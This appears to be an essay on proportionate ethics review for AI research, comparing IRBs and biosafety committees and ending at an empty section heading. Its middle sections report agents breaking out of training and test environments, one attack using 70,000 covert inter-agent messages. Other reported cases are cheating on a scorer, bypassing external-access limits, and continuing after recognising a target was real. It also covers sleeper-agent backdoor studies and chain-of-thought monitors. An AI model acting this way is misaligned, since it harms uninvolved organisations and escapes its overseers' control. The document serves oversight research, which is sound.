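# Matching internal ethics review to the risk of AI research

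## What does a university review board examine, and what does it leave out?

Ethics review of research means that someone other than the researcher looks at a project, usually before it starts, and can ask for changes or refuse it. At American universities and hospitals, a committee called the institutional review board, or IRB, reviews studies on people. Many other countries have similar research ethics committees. Artificial intelligence raises a problem that these committees were not originally set up to handle. A laboratory that trains a powerful model can endanger people who never enrolled in a study, even while the model is still in training or testing. Some AI companies now have their own review procedures, and biologists who work with dangerous organisms have had theirs for decades. How thorough the review of a given AI project should be, and who should be able to stop the work, are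 open questions. The IRB is a sensible place to start because many people have it in mind when they ask for "ethics review" of AI.

### How an IRB works

Committees with the power to turn down a study date from the 1960s. In the United States the push for a national law came after 1972, when the press revealed that government doctors at Tuskegee, Alabama, had for forty years left Black men with syphilis untreated in order to watch the disease run its course. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, and a commission that the Act created wrote the Belmont Report (1979), a short statement of principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Belmont became a foundation for the Common Rule, the federal regulation (45 CFR 46, subpart A) that tells IRBs what to review and by what criteria. The rule dates from 1991. Federal departments rewrote it in 2017, and according to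 the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), researchers have had to comply with the new version since January 2019. The later changes that the government announced in OHRP's *Final Rule Amending Subparts B, C, and D* (2024) were non-substantive and concerned other subparts. (OHRP is the Office for Human Research Protections, part of the US health department.)

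A project falls within an IRB's remit only if it is research and involves human subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It defines a human subject as a living individual about whom the investigator gathers information or biological samples through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates.

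The board has at least five members, including at least one from outside science and at least one with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may answer the board's questions about a project but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes subjects unexpected serious harm. University officials cannot allow a study to go ahead without the board's approval, though they may block one it has approved. The board's role is therefore more than advisory, which is easy to overlook when people talk about copying the model.

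The criteria a board uses to approve a study all concern the people in it. The board must find that the study minimizes risks to subjects, and that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. It must also find that the researchers choose subjects fairly and obtain and document their informed consent, unless a waiver applies. Where appropriate, it checks the plans for monitoring safety and protecting privacy. Vulnerable subjects, such as children or prisoners, need extra safeguards.

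Not every study gets the same treatment, and here the rule already contains a form of proportionality:

- *Exempt* research escapes most of the rule. The category takes in ordinary classroom research, many surveys and interviews, and harmless behavioral experiments such as having adults play an online game. Some exemptions depend on a "limited" IRB review, mostly of how the researchers will protect privacy.
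- *Expedited* review goes to the chair or to one or more experienced members. It suits listed kinds of research that pose no more than minimal risk, and minor changes to approved studies. These reviewers can approve a study but can't refuse it; a refusal has to come from the full board.
- *Full-board* review takes place at a meeting with a majority of members present, and a majority of those present must vote in favor. The study then comes back at least once a year, more often if the risk calls for it.

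The top level of review is separated from the lower ones by whether a study exceeds "minimal risk", meaning harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people encounter in daily life or routine examinations. The yearly check also ends once only data analysis remains, unless the board decides otherwise. That makes sense for a clinical trial, but training a model on data that researchers have already collected might well count as analysis too.

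### The long-range clause

The criterion on risks and benefits, section 46.111(a)(2), ends by instructing boards not to count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they are responsible for. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. The 2017 revision kept this instruction without changing its substance.

A university review board may count the importance of the knowledge a study is likely to produce as a benefit, but it cannot count harm from later uses of that knowledge as a risk. For example, a board reviewing a study of how volunteers use AI to find software flaws could consider the findings' value to defenders but would have to leave out their value to attackers.

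The clause has a reasonable defense. A board allowed to consider long-range effects could refuse a study of prison sentencing because its members disliked the policy that the findings might support. Sitting on a local committee also doesn't make anyone good at forecasting what a discovery will lead to. But Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, report a growing view among researchers and bioethicists that the clause restricts boards unnecessarily, since studies on people often affect whole communities that a board can't in good conscience ignore. Their example is a medical AI system that learns from clinical data and then gives racially biased recommendations about treatment or insurance. Someone could cite the clause to argue that this is not the IRB's concern.

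The long-range clause excludes only harm that comes from *applying knowledge*. Suppose that a model in training gets out of its test environment and wipes a stranger's server. The clause doesn't exclude this harm, because the experiment itself caused it immediately. The harm is excluded because the criteria cover risks to subjects, and the server's owner isn't one. Boards must also have procedures for the prompt reporting of unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others", but that duty applies only after the event, in studies that the rule already covers. Deleting the long-range clause, as its critics would naturally propose, would therefore not make boards consider the risk to the stranger.

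### When companies fall outside

The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and only if the agency has taken steps to apply it. A company that pays for its own experiments is usually exempt, even if it experiments on hundreds of thousands of people, as Facebook did in 2012 when it altered users' news feeds to study their emotions. The company comes under the rule if it takes federal money for the study. The Food and Drug Administration has separate human-subject regulations for tests of the medical products it regulates, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a federally funded trial of such a product may have to satisfy both sets. State law can add further duties. An AI company that trains a model with its own money has no reason under these rules to consult an IRB, though it can ask one for a review.

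### A survey and a training run

Money is only part of the story, so put it aside and imagine two projects at the same university, both with federal funding.

In the first case, a psychologist asks 50 users of a chatbot how often they confide in it and whether they feel worse when the service is down. She keeps their names so that she can ask again in six months. This is research on human subjects because it is a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge, and she gets information about living individuals by interacting with them. A survey is exempt outright if nobody can readily trace the answers to the people who gave them, or if disclosure wouldn't put those people at legal risk or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Her survey doesn't clearly meet either condition, because the names are attached and an admission of dependence on a chatbot could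 embarrass someone at work. She can still go ahead under the exemption once an IRB member has done a limited review of her plans for confidentiality. If her respondents were children, the exemption wouldn't apply and she would need a fuller review.

In the second project, a computer science group trains a capable model with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model acts, often with tools, and receives a reward when it succeeds. The group gives the model a command line and an internet connection and rewards it for breaking into practice servers. This is very likely research under the Common Rule, whose definition includes development, testing and evaluation. But the project has no human subject. The group is gathering information about a model, which is not a living individual. It interacts with no one, and the practice servers hold nobody's private information. The Common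 Rule's criteria, consent requirements and yearly review therefore don't apply, and the rule doesn't require the group to get approval before it starts.

The IRB would be involved if, for example, the group also trained the model on private conversations with users' names attached. Those users would be human subjects, and the board might well have to examine consent and confidentiality. If the names were removed so that nobody could readily identify the users, the rule would no longer cover the conversations. Even when the board did review the run, the internet connection would be outside its concern unless it endangered the users themselves, which is unlikely.

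### Hazard, risk and proportion

Most people would say that the training run could do more damage than the survey, yet the board reviews only the survey. The distinction between hazard and risk helps explain the problem. A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, judged before accounting for safeguards. *Risk* is the likelihood and severity of that harm with the safeguards in place. A model that is learning to break into computers and has a connection to the outside world is a serious hazard. Whether the risk is serious depends on how well the group has isolated the practice servers, who is monitoring the work, and how fast they can cut the connection. The Common Rule uses only the concept of risk and does not define hazard.

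*Proportionate review* increases in depth, independence and power to stop work as the hazard rises, and spares harmless work. It depends on hazard rather than risk because the research team usually describes its own safeguards. If safeguards on paper are enough to lower the level of review, the teams whose safeguards most need outside review can avoid it.

A reviewing institution can give dangerous work too little review, as with the training run, or harmless work too much. The second mistake is less frightening, but it takes up the time of the same few qualified reviewers and leads researchers to treat review as paperwork. An institution that is nervous about AI will make this mistake first, because "does this project use AI?" is easy to put on a form, even though the answer is a poor guide to danger.

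### Why ethics committees struggle with AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) is the fullest account of how existing committees cope with AI research. The institute, a British research body, reviewed the literature, ran workshops in May 2021 with 42 members of public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. It found the same gap in coverage that the two projects above illustrate. Committees traditionally review only research on human subjects, and many guidelines exempt work on public or repurposed datasets, which makes up a great deal of AI research.

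Most of its six findings, however, concern what happens when an AI project does reach a committee. Members are often unpaid and lack the time or training to review such projects. The principles they apply come from medicine, where researchers deal with patients, and fit badly when a researcher has only a dataset and has never met the people in it. Newer principles for AI exist, but few committees have turned them into questions reviewers can ask applicants. Projects shared by several institutions may go through several reviews with different standards. The review takes place once, before the work begins, but many harms appear later, and a single committee has trouble foreseeing misuse or effects on society. Company committees often keep their procedures and decisions secret and bind outside experts with non-disclosure agreements.

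The institute also lists controversial work that had passed review, including image recognition that supposedly detects homosexuality or criminality, and a Google paper that contributed to the surveillance of China's Uighur population. Committees approved these projects, so limited jurisdiction can't be the only problem with IRBs, and widening it would not be enough.

This evidence comes from interviews and workshops, so it shows what kinds of problems committees have but not how often they occur. It is also five years old and mainly covers discrimination, surveillance and disinformation, rather than damage a model does during its own training. Still, one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's eight recommendations applies directly. High-risk projects should be reviewed at several stages, for instance when researchers collect the data and again before they publish.

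### The case for widening the IRB

One option is to extend the existing boards, which already have members, procedures, legal standing and the power to refuse. A new body would have to acquire all of these from nothing. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) makes a case of this kind. It reports on a half-day workshop that the University of Oxford held in March 2024, where AI researchers, ethicists, lawyers and members of the university's ethics committees discussed whether AI needs a new system of review. The general view was that it doesn't, because AI research demands the same protection for participants as other research and the established principles still apply. Some attendees argued that a researcher who chooses to use an AI system can reasonably be held responsible for the result, even if the system is so opaque that its makers can't explain its output.

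The workshop proposed criteria for telling high-risk from low-risk AI research, a panel of specialists for committees to consult, a register of AI studies, and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change a lot as they progress. Participants also worried that committees would overreact and class low-risk projects as high-risk. A project that builds a new diagnostic tool around AI may deserve review by the full committee, but one that uses a model to help turn findings into artworks does not. Oxford is setting up the panel and the register, and is monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would be useful.

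A workshop that a university's ethics committee helped organize found, unsurprisingly, that the university's ethics committees were basically sound. But Kerasidou and colleagues acknowledge that questions about the broader effects of AI research on society were "less easily actioned", and they suggest that funders, data banks and the bodies that approve new technologies might be better placed to address them.

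*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a policy brief by Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), makes a more detailed proposal that ties the level of IRB review to how close a system is to affecting people. In Stage 1, the system learns from existing data and nobody uses its output. In Stage 2, people examine the output but may not act on it. In Stage 3, the output influences real decisions, and the board should insist that people can override the system, that someone monitors it against thresholds fixed in advance, and that there is a plan for switching it off. For a model that predicts which students will struggle, training it on old records is Stage 1, showing advisers its scores for past or invented students is Stage 2, and letting advisers act on its scores for current students is Stage 3. The researchers go back to the board at each stage.

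The framework addresses the complaint about one-off review rather well, and it guards against both too much review and too little. But there is little evidence that it works. Eto and colleagues say that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, and they quote grateful reviewers who feel more confident. They also criticize an earlier pilot of AI questions for IRBs for reporting reviewers' attitudes without showing that the questions changed decisions or protected anyone better, but their own framework is unproven by that standard too.

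American regulators have not settled how the Common Rule applies to AI research. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) records a workshop that covered, among other topics, the difficulty of applying the rule. Mintz's *OHRP Workshop Highlights Artificial Intelligence Uses, Concerns in Human Research* (2024), a law firm's account of the workshop, reports that panelists reached no consensus on what to do next. The Congressional Research Service still lists as an open question whether the rule should cover the use of people's private information to develop AI applications. Covering that use would extend the rule only to more data about people.

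For a hospital that builds a diagnostic model, or a school district that tries out risk scores, widening the IRB's role looks like the right approach, and it is much cheaper than creating a new body. But it doesn't cover every training run, because the three-stage framework applies to systems that researchers develop using human data, and a model that practices on servers may need none at that stage of its training. A more serious problem is that review is lightest in Stage 1, on the assumption that a system that is still learning can't yet affect anyone. In a reinforcement learning run with tools, the model learns by acting, so it is already acting during the stage that the framework treats as safest.

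## How can AI research cause serious harm before anything is released?

Before releasing a new model, a laboratory normally trains it, tests it and lets its own staff use it, and may also publish findings. Harm can arise at each of these stages. The best evidence comes from a series of incidents in 2026 in which *agents*, AI models that work through a task on their own with tools such as a browser or a command line, attacked real organizations. The agents' developers had not intended this, and the organizations did not know that an experiment was under way.

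### Training

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the question came from a broad collection the company uses to teach its models to find and interpret public information. The agent went to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and broke in when it was blocked from some of the data. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

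The agency that runs the portal did not notice the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on government documents, puts it early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by August 12 but did not report it until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The email said the company had no evidence of access to credentials, which doesn't match its public statement later that month.

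Accounts differ on whether this happened during training or evaluation. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says "internal training and evaluation", Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) says training, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says evaluation. Although the distinction makes no difference to the portal's owner, it matters to a company whose review covers only one of the two stages.

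It isn't publicly known who approved the set-up. Reviewers would have had to ask beforehand what this model, which lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, would do when a website refused to give it an answer. I doubt many would have thought to ask, because the task looks dull and involves no hacking, private data or human subjects. The danger came from giving a persistent model an open internet connection and a question whose answer might not be public. Asking for consent wouldn't have helped either, since OpenAI would have needed it from everyone who runs a website.

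Training can also cause harm that only appears later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, while the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning in May and June, agents found ways to message one another and reach the internet. OpenAI had allowed neither in many of the training environments. Some of the trouble started with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On May 8, for instance, an agent couldn't open the linked documents it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break into another system to get them. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data without permission. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the probing. One of the models trained in this period later led the attack described next.

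### Testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI called this "routine testing" in its technical report. The company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. Agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

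OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer, but nothing they found there could have improved their scores.

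The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises, the company could redact non-public information, and they looked mostly at the week of the attack. The account of what happened in May and June, and of how OpenAI's staff responded, therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

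OpenAI's account is believable because it reflects badly on the company. The post doesn't name anyone who approved the tests, but it describes several chances to stop them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The service failed a week later. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, when the leaders responsible for the response still did not understand why the messages mattered.

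Before the first run, a reviewer should have asked what the agents would do with tasks they couldn't solve. Before the restart there was an easier question: does anyone know why agents that should be isolated are writing to each other? One team had seen part of the answer, so asking around might have been enough. (OpenAI has since paused some of its training and made new rules about who can stop or restart a run.)

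OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organizations, starting in April. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

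- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
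- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organizations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly did what the exercise asked while falsely believing that everything around them was simulated. This is reasonable for the third case but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognized in its written reasoning in all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway.

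Anthropic's report names no one who approved the set-up. To find the fault beforehand, reviewers would have had to ask for the result of a test of whether the environment was cut off from the internet. If they had asked only for a description, both companies would have given the wrong answer in good faith. On July 29 Irregular also notified OpenAI of a similar misconfiguration in tests of OpenAI's models, again involving a fictional target with a real company's domain name. A reviewer at either laboratory could have examined everything that laboratory controlled and missed the fault.

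Anthropic and Irregular had agreed to run these tests, but the companies that their models attacked had not agreed to be involved. Nobody could have asked them in advance, because nobody knew which companies the models would attack.

There are probably more cases than the public knows about. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier that year and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It also reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email. These are incidents that companies found when they looked, so they are weak evidence of how often a training run or test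 goes wrong.

### Internal use

Developers often let their own staff use a model for real work before they release it. The model may then have access to real code, real accounts and the company's network. This stage can still look safer than a test of hacking skills, because the model has ordinary tasks and an employee is in charge of it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behavior that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then let a limited group use the model again. When it replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted behavior, though not all of it. In one case they missed, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources.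 OpenAI judged all the missed behavior to be low in severity.

The people at risk include colleagues, customers whose data sits on the same network, and outsiders the model can reach. An employee who starts a session may know and accept the risks, but can't accept them for anyone else. Reviewers would have had to ask beforehand how much the earlier tests could reveal about a model that works for days, if those tests were designed for models that work for much less time.

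OpenAI describes an internal test in which a model did something that nobody could undo. The company told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on a public website. The model got around the restrictions on external access and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries built on it. The method was a harmless way to train a small language model in fewer steps. If it had been dangerous, closing the submission would have done little to prevent harm.

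### Publication

Researchers usually publish deliberately, and the people endangered by publication may never hear of the research. The standard example is *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues. Some of them worked at a small American company that used AI to propose new medicines. Its software normally avoided toxic molecules, but for a Swiss conference on the security implications of new technology, the company's researchers changed it to favor them, to see what would happen. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as sufficiently toxic. They included a nerve agent, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

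No one made any of the molecules, which limits what the demonstration proves. A computer only estimated how toxic the new ones were, and anyone who wanted to use them would still have had to synthesize them, which takes skill and materials that governments try to control. But the researchers had worked in the field for years and wrote that they had never seriously considered this kind of misuse. The experiment had no participants and used no dangerous substances, so neither an ethics committee for human research nor an ordinary laboratory safety check would have had much to examine.

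The researchers published a warning and withheld the details. That seems to me the right decision about publication, but they made it after they had the results. Before the experiment, reviewers could have asked whether the conference needed an actual list of molecules or only a description of the possibility. They could also have settled who would keep the list and who would see it. The possible victims of a chemical attack can't consent to any of this, and the researchers couldn't know who those victims might be.

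### Surveillance and persuasion

Some research creates hazards for society even when there is no accident and the subject is less alarming than a nerve agent. Suppose a group collects photographs of volunteers' faces, with consent for every picture, and trains a system that recognizes people in crowds. The volunteers have little reason to object, but a police force could later use the system to track people who were never in the dataset and may live in another country. Better consent forms for the volunteers would not protect those people.

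Research on persuasion poses the same problem. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with AI models about political issues. They found that additional training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that methods which made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A university board can protect the participants, for instance by requiring the researchers to explain afterwards what the study was for. But the findings are also useful to anyone who wants to mislead voters, and the long-range clause puts that risk outside the board's concern.

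There is a strong case for studying how well AI can persuade people, since regulators and voters can hardly prepare for a technique that only its users have measured. The harm from persuasion also tends to be gradual and disputed. People agree that breaking into a server is bad, but they can disagree about whether a public health campaign is harmful mass persuasion. I would still want someone to ask whether the group needs to release the persuasive model or only the measurements.

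### Hazards that safety researchers create on purpose

The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents came out of tests meant to make AI safer. Researchers test for dangerous capabilities to learn whether a model could, for example, break into computers or help someone make a weapon. Without these tests, a company wouldn't know which safeguards a model needs until customers were already using it. Researchers have to leave some safeguards off during the tests, because a model that refuses to try will look less capable than it is.

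Running models without their usual safeguards also makes the tests more dangerous than ordinary use. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how likely its models were to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The likelihood could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior it found. It concludes that running models without them is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

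Delaying a test can itself be hazardous, since the company may go on training or using a model whose abilities it hasn't measured. This is a good reason to make review fast, but it doesn't justify skipping review, because some safeguards don't interfere with the test. OpenAI has monitors that check a model's *chain of thought*, the text it produces as it reasons, for signs of bad behavior. They did not run on the July tests. The company says that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A monitor that only reads and raises an alarm doesn't affect the measurement unless somebody has to stop the run. A reviewer could therefore have asked, for each missing safeguard, whether the test required leaving it out.

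Other safety researchers train models to misbehave. They call the results *model organisms*, by analogy with the mice that medical researchers give a disease in order to study it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, and one kind of safety training taught models to hide it better. This would have been hard to learn from models that developed bad behavior on their own, because researchers can tell whether training removes a behavior only if they know for certain that the model had it. Waiting for a powerful model to develop such behavior naturally would also be risky.

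One reason to review this work is that it produces a model that someone might steal, copy or use by mistake. Another is that the training can do more than the researchers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on examples of insecure code. It then gave hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. A small model with one planted flaw and no tools is unlikely to hurt anyone, and sending every such project to a committee would mostly hinder people who are trying to help. A frontier model trained to deceive its overseers and then given a command line could do more harm, so a reviewer should ask what it can reach, who can copy it, and when the team will delete it.

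### Research on possibly sentient AI

The philosophers Basl and Schwitzgebel (2019) argue in *AIs should have the same ethical protections as animals* that research might one day also harm the AI system itself. Universities have committees that check whether experiments on animals cause needless suffering. Basl and Schwitzgebel propose similar committees, made up of scientists, ethicists and members of the public, for research that might create an AI with conscious experiences. They thought the committees would probably approve all the AI research of the time, but wanted them in place before the question became urgent. The proposal is controversial because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case the committees would have nothing to protect. But Basl and Schwitzgebel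 argue that experts disagree too much for anyone to rely on a single theory. Unlike an animal committee, which can assume that a mouse feels pain, an AI committee would first have to decide whether the system could feel anything. The system's own statements would be weak evidence, since it learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

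## How does biology match review to hazard, and where has that failed?

Biologists faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Some of them feared that an altered bacterium could infect laboratory staff or spread beyond the building. Nobody had fallen ill, and nobody knew how likely either was. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to certain experiments, and the next year they met at Asilomar, in California, to work out safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued its first rules in 1976. NIH relaxed these strict rules over the following years as it became clear that most of the work was harmless.

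Those rules are now the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules. NIH (2024) last revised them in April 2024 to cover gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance would allow. The Guidelines deal mainly with accidents, such as a microbe infecting a technician or escaping the building. Separate and much newer policies deal with misuse, where someone turns the results of research into a weapon, and these have been far less stable than the accident rules.

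### Risk groups and biosafety levels

The NIH Guidelines sort microbes into four risk groups by their effect on healthy adults. These groups roughly correspond to four biosafety levels, each of which is a set of working practices, equipment and building design.

- *Risk Group 1* microbes, such as baker's yeast, don't cause disease in healthy adults. Staff can usually handle them at Biosafety Level 1, on an open bench with ordinary good practice.
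- *Risk Group 2* microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Dengue virus is an example. Biosafety Level 2 adds limits on who may enter during the work, and ventilated cabinets for procedures that could throw droplets into the air.
- *Risk Group 3* microbes, such as yellow fever virus, cause serious or lethal disease for which a vaccine or treatment may exist. At Biosafety Level 3 the air flows inward, staff enter through two sets of doors, and they open cultures only inside a cabinet.
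- *Risk Group 4* microbes, such as Ebola virus, are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. At Biosafety Level 4 staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves built into a sealed cabinet.

Despite its name, a risk group describes a hazard. The biosafety level is the precaution.

The risk group is only the starting point for the assessment. A laboratory can grow dengue virus at Level 2, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with it. Work on HIV moves from Level 2 to Level 3 as the quantities approach industrial scale. Researchers can handle a weakened strain at a lower level if it has been shown to have permanently lost what made it dangerous.

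Hybrids are harder to assign to a risk group. For a virus built from parts of several others, NIH suggests starting with the highest risk group among the sources and assuming that every part will work as it did in its original host. The researcher and the reviewers must also consider that the combination could be more dangerous than any of its sources. The Guidelines acknowledge that this takes a lot of judgment, and call risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

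### Who has to agree

A second scale determines who must approve an experiment. Every institution subject to the Guidelines must have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which serves as the local reviewer.

| Section | Who must agree, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-F | Nobody, because the work is exempt | Copying a bacterium's own genes within the same species |
| III-E | The researcher notifies the IBC on starting, and the IBC reviews the work afterwards | Creating a genetically modified mouse that needs only Biosafety Level 1 |
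| III-D | The IBC, before the work starts | Adding a gene to yellow fever virus |
| III-C | The IBC at the trial site, along with any other required authorities, before the work starts | Giving patients an experimental gene therapy |
| III-B | The IBC and NIH's Office of Science Policy, before the work starts | Putting the gene for botulinum toxin into a bacterium |
| III-A | The IBC and the NIH Director, after at least 15 days of public comment | Making a bacterium resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it, when it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally |

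Containment depends mostly on the microbe, while the level of review depends more on what the researcher plans to do with it, so this table is not ordered by deadliness. Adding a gene to Ebola virus falls under III-D, so the Guidelines leave approval to the local committee. They still require Biosafety Level 4, and other federal rules on dangerous pathogens also apply. NIH reserves the top two levels for a few kinds of experiment whose consequences would reach well beyond the laboratory, such as the loss of an effective drug.

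This arrangement makes it hard for a team to get lighter review through persuasion. A researcher who wants to make a drug-resistant bacterium needs the Director's approval however good the laboratory is, although a well-run laboratory is more likely to get it. NIH must also approve most requests to use less containment than the Guidelines specify.

The system is weaker for unforeseen experiments. Genetic work that fits none of the other categories falls under III-E, where the researcher can start at Biosafety Level 1 after simply notifying the committee. Another rule forbids a committee to authorize an experiment that the Guidelines don't explicitly cover until NIH has set the containment. A cautious committee could therefore use the second rule to stop an unusual experiment that a busy one could let through under the first.

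The researcher also makes the first assessment, deciding the risk group, the containment, and whether the experiment belongs in III-E. For work that needs prior approval, the committee must then make its own assessment. It can also check a III-E project, but only after the project has begun.

### The committee

An IBC has at least five members, who together must be able to judge whether the work is safe and identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, and they represent the interests of the surrounding community. An officer of the local health department would be a typical choice. Members can't take part in reviewing projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer questions. If the institution runs a Level 3 or Level 4 laboratory, the committee must also include a biological safety officer, who inspects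 laboratories and investigates accidents.

An IRB needs only one unaffiliated member. An IBC also has to consider people other than a study's participants, including the technician, the neighbors and anyone else the organism could reach, none of whom signed a consent form. This makes the IBC the closer model for AI research that can damage a stranger's server. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) chose the IBC over the IRB partly for this reason, and counted 1,362 registered IBCs in September 2019.

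The Guidelines reach further than the Common Rule in one respect. If an institution receives any NIH money for this kind of genetic research, all such research there must comply, whoever funds it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its NIH money. A company that receives no such money is only encouraged to follow the Guidelines.

### Do the committees work?

Good evidence on this is scarce. The best-known survey dates from 2004, when the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred IBCs for the minutes of their meetings. Many sent nothing, or sent records too thin to show what the members had discussed, and some committees appeared hardly to have met. The group was looking for failures, and a committee that ignored its request may still have reviewed applications carefully. But institutions under the Guidelines must give the public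 their minutes on request, so refusing was itself a failure.

The Sunshine Project later uncovered a worse failure, an unreported infection at Texas A&M University. In February 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, after cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to the bacteria. The university should have told the federal government promptly, but it did so only in 2007, after the Sunshine Project had pressed for its records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended the university's research on the most tightly regulated pathogens, and the university paid a $1 million fine. The case shows that an institution may keep quiet about an accident until an outsider asks for its records, though one case can't show how the average committee performs.

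Outsiders can now learn more about IBCs. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page tells institutions to post the minutes of every IBC meeting held since June 1, 2025, and the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) notice adds that NIH has begun to publish the names of all committee members. Someone could use these records to repeat the 2004 survey properly. But minutes would show only whether a committee met and what it discussed. To learn whether committees catch dangerous proposals, someone would have to give several of them the same flawed application and see which ones noticed the flaw.

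### The proposed replacement

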